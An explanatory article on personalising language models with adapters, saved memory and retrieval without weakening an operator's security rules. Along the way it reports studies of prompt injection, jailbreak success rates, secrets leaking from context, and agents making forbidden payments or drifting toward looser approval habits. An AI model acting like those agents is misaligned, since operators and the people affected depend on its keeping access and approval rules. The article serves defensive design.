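# Personalising language models while keeping security boundaries intact

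## What is personalised, and what counts as a security boundary

A personalised language model is a general-purpose text generator adapted to one person or organisation. This can range from a saved note that a user likes short answers to extra training on years of that user's letters. Personalisation spares people from explaining themselves at the start of every conversation, and it lets a company use one model for many jobs. A company also has rules about who may see its information and who may spend its money, and these must hold for every user, however personalised the assistant is. This is difficult because operators write many of the rules as plain text for the model to read, and much of the personal information reaches the model in the same way.

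Suppose a company gives one assistant to four employees. Alice works in personnel, Bob and Dana are engineers, and Charlie is a manager. The assistant searches company documents, drafts letters and can submit payments. Engineers are not allowed to see pay data, and a payment above 5,000 euros needs a second approver. Bob wants terse answers with the code first, and Alice wants drafts that sound like her own letters. Neither request conflicts with the company's rules, but some ways of meeting these requests weaken those rules.

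### The parts of the assistant

All four employees share the base model, which is the language model before it was personalised. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed. Anything the company adds is either extra weights or text.

An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to the frozen base model. Alice's adapter might be trained on her past letters, and the serving software would load it whenever she logs in.

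The text is the runtime context, which is everything the model reads when it answers. It usually opens with the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the conversation. The operator is the organisation that deploys the assistant and sets its rules, in this case the employer. Anthropic uses "operator" in much the same way, for the businesses that build on its programming interface as distinct from the end users. In a guide to the prompt format of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) instead puts the operator's instructions in a "developer message" and keeps "system message" for settings such as the current date.

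User memory is text about a user that the software saves between conversations and later puts back into the context. *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several forms of user information: a profile with fixed fields such as age, a description in prose, preferences inferred from clicks and corrections, and a store of past interactions. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, a personal agent (an assistant that can also act through software tools). OpenClaw keeps long-term memory, the user's profile and the defaults for using tools in separate text files. The paper writes the update as $S_{t+1} = \Phi(S_t, o_t, a_t)$, where $S_t$ is the saved state, $o_t$ is what the agent observed and $a_t$ is what it did. A remark that Bob makes on Monday can therefore be part of the input on Thursday. Adapters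 and saved memories make up the stored state, the personalisation that persists between requests.

In retrieval, the software searches a store of company documents and adds the matching passages to the context, so the model can answer from a travel policy that was never in its training data. Each document normally has an access control list, which names the people and groups allowed to read it. The conversation itself comes last in the context, ending with the latest request.

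A participant in an interaction is anyone who provides input to it or will see its output. So a supplier is a participant when their invoice is in the context, and Dana is a participant if Alice forwards her the answer.

### The answer as a sample

These parts fit into one expression. A personalised answer $y$ for user $u$ is a sample from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim p_{\theta + \phi_u}(y \mid c, m, d, x)$$

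- $c$ is the operator's rules, as written in the system prompt
- $m$ is the user memory that the software has put into the context
- $d$ is the retrieved documents
- $x$ is the request, together with the conversation so far
- $\theta$ is the weights of the base model, and $\phi_u$ is the change that the user's adapter makes to them

The model produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the context and the tokens already written:

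$$p_{\theta + \phi_u}(y \mid c, m, d, x) = \prod_t p_{\theta + \phi_u}(y_t \mid c, m, d, x, y_{<t})$$

Luo and colleagues use a shorter form, $y = \mathrm{LLM}(x, U, M)$, where $U$ is a compact representation of the user and $M$ is memory. This is enough to describe personalisation, but for security it helps to include $c$ and $\phi_u$ as well, because the operator's rules enter the longer formula as one more condition on the answer. These rules can make a forbidden answer very unlikely, but nothing in the formula makes its probability zero.

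### How an adapter changes the weights

The usual way to build an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of matrices, and each matrix turns an input vector $v$ into an output vector. Take one such matrix, $W_0$, with $n$ rows and $k$ columns. Full fine-tuning would adjust all $n \times k$ of its entries. LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ with $n$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns:

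$$W_0 v \;\rightarrow\; W_0 v + BAv$$

The number $r$ is the rank, and it is small. It limits the change, since $BA$ can move the output only along $r$ independent directions. Training begins with $B$ at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until data has shaped it. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which leaves the count below as it is.)

GPT-3, the largest model in the LoRA experiments, has a width of 12,288, and a square matrix of that size holds $12{,}288^2 = 150{,}994{,}944$ numbers. At rank 4, $A$ and $B$ together hold $4 \times (12{,}288 + 12{,}288) = 98{,}304$, or one for every 1,536 in the original. Hu and colleagues cut the file for a fitted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only two kinds of matrix in each layer. This makes a separate adapter for each employee practical, since a hundred fitted versions need about 354 gigabytes, including the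 base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

A small adapter file can have a large effect on a model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512 and found equal performance on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that the adapter covered all the layers and training used suitable settings. LoRA fell behind only when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. Even at rank 1, an adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. The experiments measured how well the models learned their training tasks and did not test security, but they give an approver little reason to accept an adapter just because it is small.

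Standard LoRA also acts at every token position. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests an adapter that is active only while the model processes the prompt and is switched off while it writes the answer. When up to 512 adapters shared one 70-billion-parameter model, this prompt-only LoRA handled 1.87 times as much text per second as standard LoRA, with slightly lower quality on some tasks. The prompt includes the system prompt, so even this reduced adapter acts on the operator's rules.

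### What counts as a boundary

In conventional software, "security boundary" has a settled meaning. Microsoft's published criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix define it as a logical separation between code and data with different levels of trust. The boundary between users, for example, means that one user "cannot access or tamper with the code and data of another" without authorisation. A component counts as a boundary only if it has been explicitly named as one. The criteria also list defence-in-depth features, which make an attack harder but have limits built into their design. Microsoft does not, by default, issue security updates for bypasses of these features.

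For an assistant, a security boundary is a rule about who may learn something or what may be done. The rule must hold regardless of what the user types or what the data contains. Three kinds come up.

Some boundaries limit who may learn what. If Alice may read the salary file and Bob may not, the right answer to a question about salaries depends on who is asking and who else will see the reply. Other boundaries limit actions. For example, a payment may need a second approver's consent, even if everyone already knows the amount. The remaining kind is a refusal that applies to everybody, regardless of rank. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's published rules for model behaviour, calls these hard rules and gives a request for help with making a bomb as an example.

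The same account distinguishes hard rules from defaults, such as tone, depth, format and even point of view, which users and developers may override. Personalisation can be described as changing these defaults, as with Bob's terse answers and Alice's letter style. A well-built system would let the employees make such changes freely without moving any security boundary.

"Access or tamper" also reflects an older distinction between confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that information does not reach people who aren't allowed to have it. Integrity means that people cannot change data or actions they have no right to change. If Bob reads Dana's salary, confidentiality has failed. If he adds a line to a shared document that changes what the assistant does for Alice, integrity has failed, even though he has learned nothing. Designers of access control worked out in the 1970s that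 the two require different limits on what a program reads. Confidentiality requires that a program working for someone with low clearance not read highly classified material, and integrity requires that a program doing trusted work not read untrusted material. An assistant that reads the salary file and a supplier's e-mail for the same request runs both risks, since its reply could reveal the salaries and the supplier's text could affect a payment.

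### Enforced rules and requested rules

Any of these rules can be enforced or requested. Ordinary software applies an enforced rule outside the model, so the model cannot break it. The operator gives the model a requested rule in words, and the model follows it with a probability that varies a good deal with the model and the wording.

| Rule | Requested | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers may not see pay data | A sentence in the system prompt tells the model not to discuss pay with engineers | The search software checks the access control list before it adds a passage to the context |
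| Payments above 5,000 euros need a second approver | A sentence tells the model to obtain approval first | The payment service rejects a larger payment unless it holds a second person's approval |
| Nobody gets help with building a bomb | Training and written instructions both steer the model towards refusing | A separate filter blocks some answers, but no list of permissions settles every case |

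OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software vulnerabilities, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt contains a daily transaction limit of 5,000 dollars, which a customer can learn by extracting the prompt. But OWASP considers the fundamental fault in such cases to be that the application relies on the model for authorisation. It recommends that deterministic, auditable software perform these checks instead.

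Output formatting shows the same difference. Under the gpt-oss guide, a developer can describe the exact data format for an answer, such as a shopping list with named fields. OpenAI warns that the description on its own only influences the output. To guarantee the format, the developer has to build a grammar and apply it during sampling, which rules out any token that would break the format. The description affects the distribution only through $c$, while the grammar changes the distribution directly and can set a token's probability to zero.

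Not every rule should move into software. A payment service can compare an amount with 5,000, and a search engine can look up a name in a list, but neither can recognise that a harmless-looking paragraph reveals who is about to lose their job. Rules about meaning therefore mostly remain requests to the model. Like Microsoft's defence-in-depth features, they add protection without guaranteeing it, so an approver can value them without relying on them to protect the salary file.

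Universal refusals do not fit the division well. Developers train them into $\theta$, so they need no sentence in the context, but they too hold only with some probability. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its published rules, partly because no training can cover every situation. It also describes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as layers of the product outside the model. The location of the refusals matters for personalisation because $\phi_u$ is added directly to the weights that contain them.

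### One stream of text

The formula has separate symbols for $c$, $m$, $d$ and $x$, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. The gpt-oss software joins all the messages end to end, with marker tokens to show where each begins and which role it has. The model's developers trained it to rank the roles when instructions conflict, with the system message first, then the developer message, then the user's, and tool output near the bottom. The markers are useful, but they are tokens like the rest, and the model's ranking of roles is a learned tendency.

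In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection, in which text inside a document works as an instruction, may never have a complete cure. In SQL injection, a long-familiar attack on databases, an outsider types something into a form and the database runs it as a command. Engineers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that someone with narrower ones tricks into acting for them.

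His advice is to limit what the deputy can do. He quotes a rule of thumb from a discussion between two developers that a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. So while the supplier's invoice is in the context, the company's assistant should have no more power to submit payments than the supplier has.

Personalised weights add a second difficulty. The term $BAv$ applies to the tokens of the system prompt just as it does to the tokens of Bob's question, and no part of the network protects the rules from its effect. Suppose Bob's adapter was trained on answers he had trimmed, and his cuts included requests for confirmation. The sentence about a second approver would still be in $c$, word for word, but it might have less influence under $\theta + \phi_{\text{Bob}}$ than it did under $\theta$, and nobody could tell by reading the prompt.

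### Erosion and leakage

That imagined case is an example of erosion, a fall, caused by personalisation, in how often a rule is followed. If $q$ is the probability that an answer obeys the rule, then

$$\text{erosion} = q_{\text{without personalisation}} - q_{\text{with personalisation}}$$

for the same rule and the same requests. Either kind of stored state can cause it. Luo and colleagues list gradual damage to a model's safety training among the risks of fine-tuning on a user's data, even when the data is innocent.

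Saved text can also weaken a security boundary, and Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens without an attack. They generated everyday 24-turn conversations between a user and the agent OpenClaw, plus versions with one planted instruction, and scored the changes in the agent's saved files. Higher scores meant looser approval habits, wider use of tools or more unsupervised action. Average scores for the ordinary conversations ranged from 3.90 to 6.66 across four models. On two of them, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, the ordinary conversations scored slightly higher than the average of the attacked versions, though by less than the spread in the results. The agent seems to turn a one-off convenience ("just send it this time") into a standing default. Because the scores are based on what the agent wrote down about future behaviour, they are a warning sign of erosion but don't measure how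 often the agent broke rules.

Leakage is a different failure, in which the restricted content is already in the weights or context of an assistant that serves the wrong person. The model may be following its rules as well as ever. Let $s$ be Dana's salary. If $c$, $m$, $d$, $x$ and the weights would all be the same whatever $s$ was, then the distribution of answers would be the same too, and Bob can't learn anything about $s$ from the answers. This condition is demanding, because even a departmental pay total depends on $s$. But an operator can check it by tracing where data went, without estimating how reliably the model follows its rules.

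Retrieval breaks the condition when the search software puts the salary file into Bob's context, even with a firm instruction to keep it secret. Training can break it less visibly. Alice's adapter was trained on her letters, which include pay offers, and Thinking Machines judge that LoRA has enough capacity to store the essential information in datasets of the usual size for this kind of training. If the company lets Bob use her adapter, $\phi_u$ depends on $s$ before he types anything. Rewording the system prompt does not change that, so the company has to decide whether Bob may use the adapter at all, based on the documents it was trained on.

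## Deciding which rules the prompt may carry

Before anyone personalises the assistant, the operator needs to list its rules in writing and record whether software will enforce each one or the prompt will request it. Writing the rules down helps because some that sound clear can't be checked. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents and found that 61% stated no rules for the agent. Another 24% stated only goals, such as declining requests for private information, without explaining what counts as private. A program cannot enforce a goal like that, and two testers may disagree about whether the model met it. A rule such as "Engineers may not see pay data" becomes usable once the company has specified which engineers and which files it covers.

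### Sorting the rules

Each decision depends on whether a program can tell that a request breaks the rule, and on what a single failure costs. For the company with Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana, the list might begin like this:

| Rule | Decision | How it works | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers may not see pay data | Software enforces it | The search software leaves pay files out of an engineer's context | Bob learns Dana's salary, and nobody can undo that |
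| Payments above 5,000 euros need a second approver | Software enforces it | The payment service holds the payment until a second person approves it | More than 5,000 euros leaves on one person's word, perhaps for good |
| Letters are courteous and sound like their sender | The prompt requests it | The system prompt and Alice's saved preferences describe the tone | Alice rewrites a paragraph |
| The assistant answers only questions about work | The prompt requests it | A sentence lists the permitted topics | Usually a wasted answer, occasionally bad legal or medical advice |

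Software can enforce a large share of the rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed the written rules for three assistants, which handled customer service, in-car voice control and medical records. Of 126 rules that applied to the agent's behaviour, they judged 93 (74%) enforceable in code. All but five of those needed only simple measures, such as checking the arguments of a tool call, having the software ask the user for confirmation, or showing fixed text instead of generated text. Language models generated the medical rules because the medical benchmark had none, so the overall share is only a rough guide to what a real company would find.

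The agents' success rate was higher with enforcement on every benchmark, though the difference was not always statistically significant. On the in-car benchmark, GPT-5 completed 72% of tasks with the checks and 59% without them. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a rejected call returns an error message, so the agent can try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. It can be worth keeping an enforced rule in the prompt for the same reason, so that the agent asks for approval before the payment service rejects its call.

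In one of the customer-service checks, the software compares a ticket's owner with a user identifier that the agent supplies in its call. If the company's payment service accepted an approver's name from the assistant in the same way, enforcement of the rule would again depend on the model. The service has to take both employees' identities from their own logins. A check also enforces only what its author wrote. One that compares each amount with 5,000 euros will pass two payments of 3,000 euros to the same supplier, so the company may want to check the daily total too.

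Writing checks by hand takes time. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code (2026)* describes using a language model to translate written rules into Cedar, a language for access policies. The translation covered more than the 23 of the medical assistant's 88 rules that Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. Somebody who knows the rules should still read the result, because software applies a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

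### The arithmetic of 99%

Suppose the model follows a requested rule 99% of the time. Over 10,000 requests to which the rule applies, the expected number of failures is

$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99) = 100$$

If the model breaks a rule about tone a hundred times, Alice and her colleagues touch up a hundred letters, but if it breaks the rule requiring a second approver as often, a hundred payments worth at least 500,000 euros in total go out without one.

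If a better model raises reliability to 99.99%, the expected number of failures in 10,000 relevant requests falls to one. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is still $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. For that chance to be below 1%, the model could fail no more than about once in a million relevant requests.

The check in the payment service does not depend on the model, so it applies the same rule to every payment, whichever adapter or saved memory shaped the request. It may contain a bug, but an engineer can look for it in a few lines of code.

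### How well models follow the prompt

An approver needs to know how often the unpersonalised model follows its system prompt, because personalisation can only reduce the compliance that model already had.

Models fail to follow some rules even when the user's messages don't conflict with them. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a text-adventure game and added up to 20 simple rules, each requiring certain words under a certain condition. Although the user's messages did not conflict with any of the rules, the pass rate fell towards zero for every model as more rules were added. Real system prompts in the same study contained 5.1 rules on average. A model that followed each of five rules 95% of the time, independently, would follow all five in only about 77% of the cases that tested them all.

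Conflicts between the user and the operator add to the difficulty. Mu and colleagues also wrote 239 test cases around 14 prompts adapted from real assistants. In one case, the prompt confines the assistant to sales e-mails, but the user wants it to write to Apple's chief executive about a subscription. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, passed 83.3%.

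The usual answer to such conflicts is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. It ranks message roles from the system message down to tool output. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on this hierarchy with 3,538 examples from nine tasks. To separate the ability to do a task from the ability to rank instructions, it presents each task in three versions: with everything in a single message, with instructions from several sources that agree, and with a lower-ranked instruction that contradicts a higher one. In the third version, for example, the system message might ask for the verbs in a text while the user's message asks for a Spanish translation.

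GPT-4o scored 91.9 with a single message, 91.0 when the sources agreed and 70.0 when they conflicted. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, fell from 87.6 to 47.8, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3 to 14.0. The higher scores show that the models could do the tasks. Part of the fall came from the scoring, which penalised replies that carried out both instructions or asked which one to follow, but a company whose rule is "do only this" would also count those replies as failures.

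Newer models do much better, though unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user, five times each. Models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, compared with a 96.6% success rate when nothing conflicted. GPT 5.4 reached 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4%. Models kept to limits on topic and stance in 93.8% of cases and to limits on disclosure in 82.0%, but they obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%. That ban is one of the easiest rules to enforce, since the operator can leave the tools unconnected.

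Smaller models keep to their assigned topics less reliably than the figure for topics suggests, which matters for the last row of the table. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, system prompts that confined them to one of 21 fields. The models refused between 18 and 66% of out-of-scope requests. (The paper's text gives the range as 18 to 58%, but its detailed results include one model at 65.5%.) When the requests were disguised as in-scope ones, refusals ranged from 1 to 45%. Out-of-scope questions are often reasonable in themselves, and models are trained to answer reasonable questions. McCauley and colleagues saw a milder form of this, with average compliance of 85.8% when users openly challenged a rule and 83.1% when an ordinary-looking request would have broken it.

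An operator cannot assume that a particular model ranks the system prompt first. *How Language Models Choose Sides (2026)* reports that, of eight models, some tended to favour the system prompt, some tended to favour the user, and others showed no preference for either channel. The system prompt's advantage grew with model size in the Gemma 4 family, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found no reliable gain from size in earlier models. The newer study tested conflicts over format, wording and style, so its results apply more to rules about tone than to rules about payments.

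For payments, the closest evidence comes from *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on ten types of policy, including limits on amounts and approval by two people. In every violating case, the agent was allowed to use the tool but used it in a way that broke the policy, such as making a transfer above the limit. Without the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out a forbidden call in 98 to 99% of the episodes designed to provoke one. With the policy in its prompt, it still did so in 13 to 15%, and it turned down about 9% of legitimate requests. The failure rate should be lower in everyday use, where provocations are less frequent, although an employee in a hurry to pay a supplier has a reason to press the agent to break the policy.

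Agents also break rules in less hostile conditions. Hong and colleagues ran a customer-service test that mixed ordinary customers with some who asked for things the policy forbade. GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of runs, and GPT-5 did in 20%. Across all their tests without checks, the share ranged from 20% to 78% and was highest on tasks written to cause violations.

The rest of the system prompt also affects how well a model resists jailbreaks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of one fixed attack on an older Llama model from 2% to 58% by adding only an ordinary personality description to the system prompt.

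### Raising the rate

Better wording is the easiest way to improve compliance with rules that stay in the prompt. McCauley and colleagues found that adding an instruction to ignore override attempts to plainly stated rules raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but in that version the model also had to produce the script to pass, so the drop does not show that it broke the original rules more often.

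The next option is to train the model on conflicts between the system prompt and user messages. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 real system prompts. For each prompt, they had a language model write about five user messages that conflicted with the rules and five that did not. The messages without conflicts were meant to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. They first trained models to imitate good answers from GPT-4o, mixed with other conversational data. Then they used direct preference optimisation, which takes a better and a worse answer to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. About a third of the worse answers came from a weaker model that often failed to follow its system prompt. The rest were responses that followed a different system prompt or a looser version of the constraints.

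On the handwritten cases, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 47.3 to 66.9%. Preference training on its own did even better there, at 72.0%, but it lowered the model's score on a separate test of resistance to prompt injection from 55.5 to 46.9%, while the combination raised it to 78.5%. An operator who had looked only at the first test would have picked the wrong version. (Later training on a user's or company's data can also undo gains of this kind.)

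Contrastive decoding leaves the weights alone and changes how the software chooses each token. In Dong and colleagues' version, the model processes the conversation twice, once with the operator's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each pass produces a logit for every possible token, which is the raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. The difference between the two sets of logits is the effect of the operator's prompt, and the method adds that difference again with a strength $\alpha$:

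$$p_\alpha(y_t \mid \ldots) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z_t^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z_t^{\text{sys}} - z_t^{\text{def}})\right)$$

Here $z_t^{\text{sys}}$ denotes the logits under the operator's prompt and $z_t^{\text{def}}$ the logits under the default. At $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Under the operator's prompt their logits are 1 and 2, so the model refuses with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^2)$, about 27%. Under the default prompt the logits are −2 and 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the logit for refusing becomes $1 + (1 - (-2)) = 4$ and the one for answering stays at 2, which raises the probability of refusal to about 88%. If both prompts gave the same logits, the probability would not change.

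Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.9% of out-of-scope requests without the method and 60.6% with it at $\alpha = 1$, but the share of legitimate requests it accepted fell from 98.9% to 72.5%. Dong and colleagues got better results by replacing the default prompt with a negative one, which describes an assistant so helpful that it ignores its role. At $\alpha = 3$, the model then refused 62.8% of out-of-scope requests and still accepted 96.2% of legitimate ones. However, it caught only 4.8% of disguised out-of-scope requests, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer out-of-scope requests with the method than it did without it.

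The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the logits, so Dong and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models. Mu and colleagues tried a similar method, classifier-free guidance. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 47.3% to 57.7% before they trained the model on conflicts, but added little afterwards.

In a personalised assistant, the operator also has to decide what goes into each pass. If Bob's saved memories appear only in the pass with the operator's prompt, the method amplifies his preferences along with the rules. Putting the memories in both passes should keep most of their effect out of the difference between them.

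### Rules that software cannot check

Software will not be able to enforce many of the rules on a real list. The 33 that Hong and colleagues could not enforce fell into four groups: tone and manner, not making things up, following a set procedure, and common sense. One common-sense rule barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, and a program cannot easily determine what counts as asking. The proportion of unenforceable rules depends on the job. It was only one of the 18 in-car rules, but 23 of the 57 medical ones. A company assistant that drafts letters on any subject will probably have more such rules than one that only changes flight bookings.

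Sometimes the operator can replace a rule with a cruder one that software can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The company has to decide whether that certainty is worth annoying some customers. Similarly, "discuss the redundancies only with people who need to know" could become a list of named people who may open the file. The list would leave out someone with a good reason to ask, but the search software could enforce it.

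A separate guard model can help enforce rules that exist only in words. Shang and colleagues trained one to read the policy and each proposed tool call before the call runs. It let a forbidden call through in about 8% of the provoking episodes, compared with 13 to 15% when the agent supervised itself, and it blocked 6 to 7% of legitimate calls. The reduction is useful, but the guard is still a language model that makes mistakes, and Shang and colleagues note that operators can use complete software checks directly where they exist.

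A request in the prompt is usually enough to control tone and relevance, because the employee who reads the answer notices a failure and can easily correct it. A paragraph that hints at who will lose their job can do serious harm, so the company can require a person to read the letter before it goes out.

### Secrets in the context

Software should enforce the pay-data rule for a reason besides the failure rate. If the salary file is in Bob's context and the prompt says to keep it secret, the model may refuse every question about salaries and still reveal some information.

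Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number with instructions never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers first learned how each model tends to behave when it has a number to keep secret, then studied its answers to harmless requests. They recovered a four-digit secret exactly in 82% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, but two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable at that length.

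One explanation is that a model told to protect a value also avoids it where it would otherwise appear by chance, so the pattern of its answers depends on the secret even though no single answer contains it. In support of this, other numbers in the same context that the model was not told to protect could not be recovered. More emphatic secrecy instructions also made the protected number easier to recover from Claude Opus 4.6, with accuracy per digit rising from about chance to 64%. Firm wording, which helps with ordinary rules, can therefore make a secret value less secure.

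The conditions favoured the observer, who knew how long the number was and got most of the information from requests for other numbers. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about the number. In a smaller experiment with ordinary text, however, Fairoze and colleagues tried to tell whether particular user memories, such as a health condition, were in the context of Claude Opus 4.6. Their trained classifier's rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a language model that looked only for explicit mentions. The test covered a single user profile, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

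A filter that searches Bob's answers for Dana's salary would miss this kind of leak, because the figure never appears in them. The company therefore has to keep the pay file out of his context by checking Bob's access to whatever the assistant retrieves.

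## Choosing between context, weights and both

Once the company has set its rules, it has to decide where to keep what the assistant learns about each employee. It can save the information as text and add it to the context, train it into an adapter, or do both. In the formula for a personalised answer, saved text changes $m$, passages from a user's history change $d$, and an adapter changes $\phi_u$. The choice affects the quality of the answers and determines whether anyone can later see what the assistant has stored about Dana and remove it.

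### Text in the context

The simplest option is a saved profile, with lines such as "Bob wants the code first and no introduction". Anyone with access to the file can read it, and a correction takes effect at the next request.

Profiles work less well as they grow. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fleet Pilot* that long records contain stale and contradictory entries, which distract the model, while summaries tend to drop rare or recent preferences. Each request also sends the raw personal records to the inference service again.

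Retrieval from the user's own history keeps the prompt short. When Alice asks for a letter of congratulation, for example, the software adds only the three most similar letters she has written. This works only if her history contains something similar.

### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, gave each user an adapter and combined it with retrieval, a design that much later work starts from. They called it One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, of which LoRA is one kind.) They first trained Llama-2-7B on the tasks using other people's data. Then they froze it and trained a LoRA adapter on the history of each of 100 test users. One task was to predict which tag a user would give a film:

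| Accuracy | No past items in the prompt | One retrieved item | Four retrieved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the user's adapter | 47.8% | 58.7% | 62.2% |
| With the user's adapter | 60.0% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

The adapter added 12 points when the prompt contained no history but only about 2 when it contained four past items, so the adapter and the history overlapped a good deal. The adapter helped more when the history had little to do with the question. In another task, predicting which paper a researcher would cite, Tan and colleagues limited each history to its least relevant items. Accuracy with retrieval fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, which was worse than with no personalisation, while the adapter scored 68.3% with either history.

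However, these users had the longest histories in the dataset. An adapter trained on a handful of examples tends to pick up their accidental features, so a profile works better for an employee who joined last week. Du and colleagues note that an adapter also becomes outdated when preferences change.

Tan and colleagues suggest that users who rely on the adapter alone can avoid showing their history to the model's provider. That is true only if someone other than the provider trains and runs the adapter, which still contains personal information. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 150 volunteers on web pages from that person's search history. On average, an adapter fitted its own person's unseen pages better than other people's by 0.107 nats per token, which makes the actual next token about 11% more probable. But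 the adapters did not improve the match with their owners' answers to a knowledge test, once the scoring corrected for a preference for common phrases. The base model had only 0.6 billion parameters, but the experiment shows that an adapter can carry personal information without being much use to the person.

### Adapters generated from documents

Training takes minutes or hours for each adapter. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, replace it with a second network, a hypernetwork $H$, which takes in a document $d$ and outputs the adapter's matrices directly. They train $H$ once, on many documents, so that the base model with the generated adapter answers as it would with the document in its context:

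$$\min_H \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(y \mid d, x) \,\|\, p_{\theta + H(d)}(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and it is zero when they are equal. The base model reads each new document once. For each layer, $H$ takes the base model's intermediate values and produces the matrices $A$ and $B$. $H$ handles a long document in pieces and stacks the results, so the total change is the sum of the changes for the pieces, $BA = \sum_k B^{(k)}A^{(k)}$.

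Generating an adapter takes less than a second. On a reading-comprehension test, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with generated adapters reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passages in its context. Charakorn and colleagues also hid a four-digit number in filler text. The adapted model recalled it almost perfectly even when the text was about 40,000 tokens long, five times what the base model can read at once. An adapter generated from the salary file could presumably store Dana's salary just as well.

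The method now works on much larger models, though not yet as well as putting the original text in context. *Internalizer* (2026) describes generated adapters for a 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Without the document in context, the adapted model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than the base model, but the developers have not yet measured the benefit on real tasks. The generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) outperforms earlier ones at answering questions about documents, but does worse than a model with the full text in context.

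Charakorn and colleagues name safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for moving into the weights, because such prompts otherwise occupy the context throughout deployment. This looks like a poor trade for an operator, because the model could still disobey the rules and nobody could check their wording by reading the context.

A further problem is that later statements in a user's history can override earlier ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *DPPM* with Dual-Path Parametric Memory. A frozen Doc-to-LoRA network first turns each segment of the history into a list of numbers. The Evidence path takes a weighted average of these lists, so that old segments keep their influence. The Delta path goes through them in order and corrects a running state. The system then combines the two results and converts them into a single adapter.

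Suppose Bob asks for examples in Python in January and in Rust in June, and the memory represents Python as 1 and Rust as −1. An equal average gives 0, whichever came first. The Delta path compares each new value $q_t$ with its state $s_{t-1}$ and corrects a fraction $\beta$ of the difference:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \beta\,(q_t - s_{t-1})$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the state moves from 1 to $1 + 0.8 \times (-1 - 1) = -0.6$, which is mostly Rust with a little Python left.

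Chen and colleagues compared the method with text memory on two benchmarks of remembered preferences, using the same four-billion-parameter model throughout:

| Accuracy | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Whole history in the context | 33.0% | 45.3% |
| Retrieval from the history | 32.5% | 58.0% |
| Facts extracted and saved as text (Mem0) | 30.5% | 75.5% |
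| Doc-to-LoRA applied directly | 24.9% | 30.1% |
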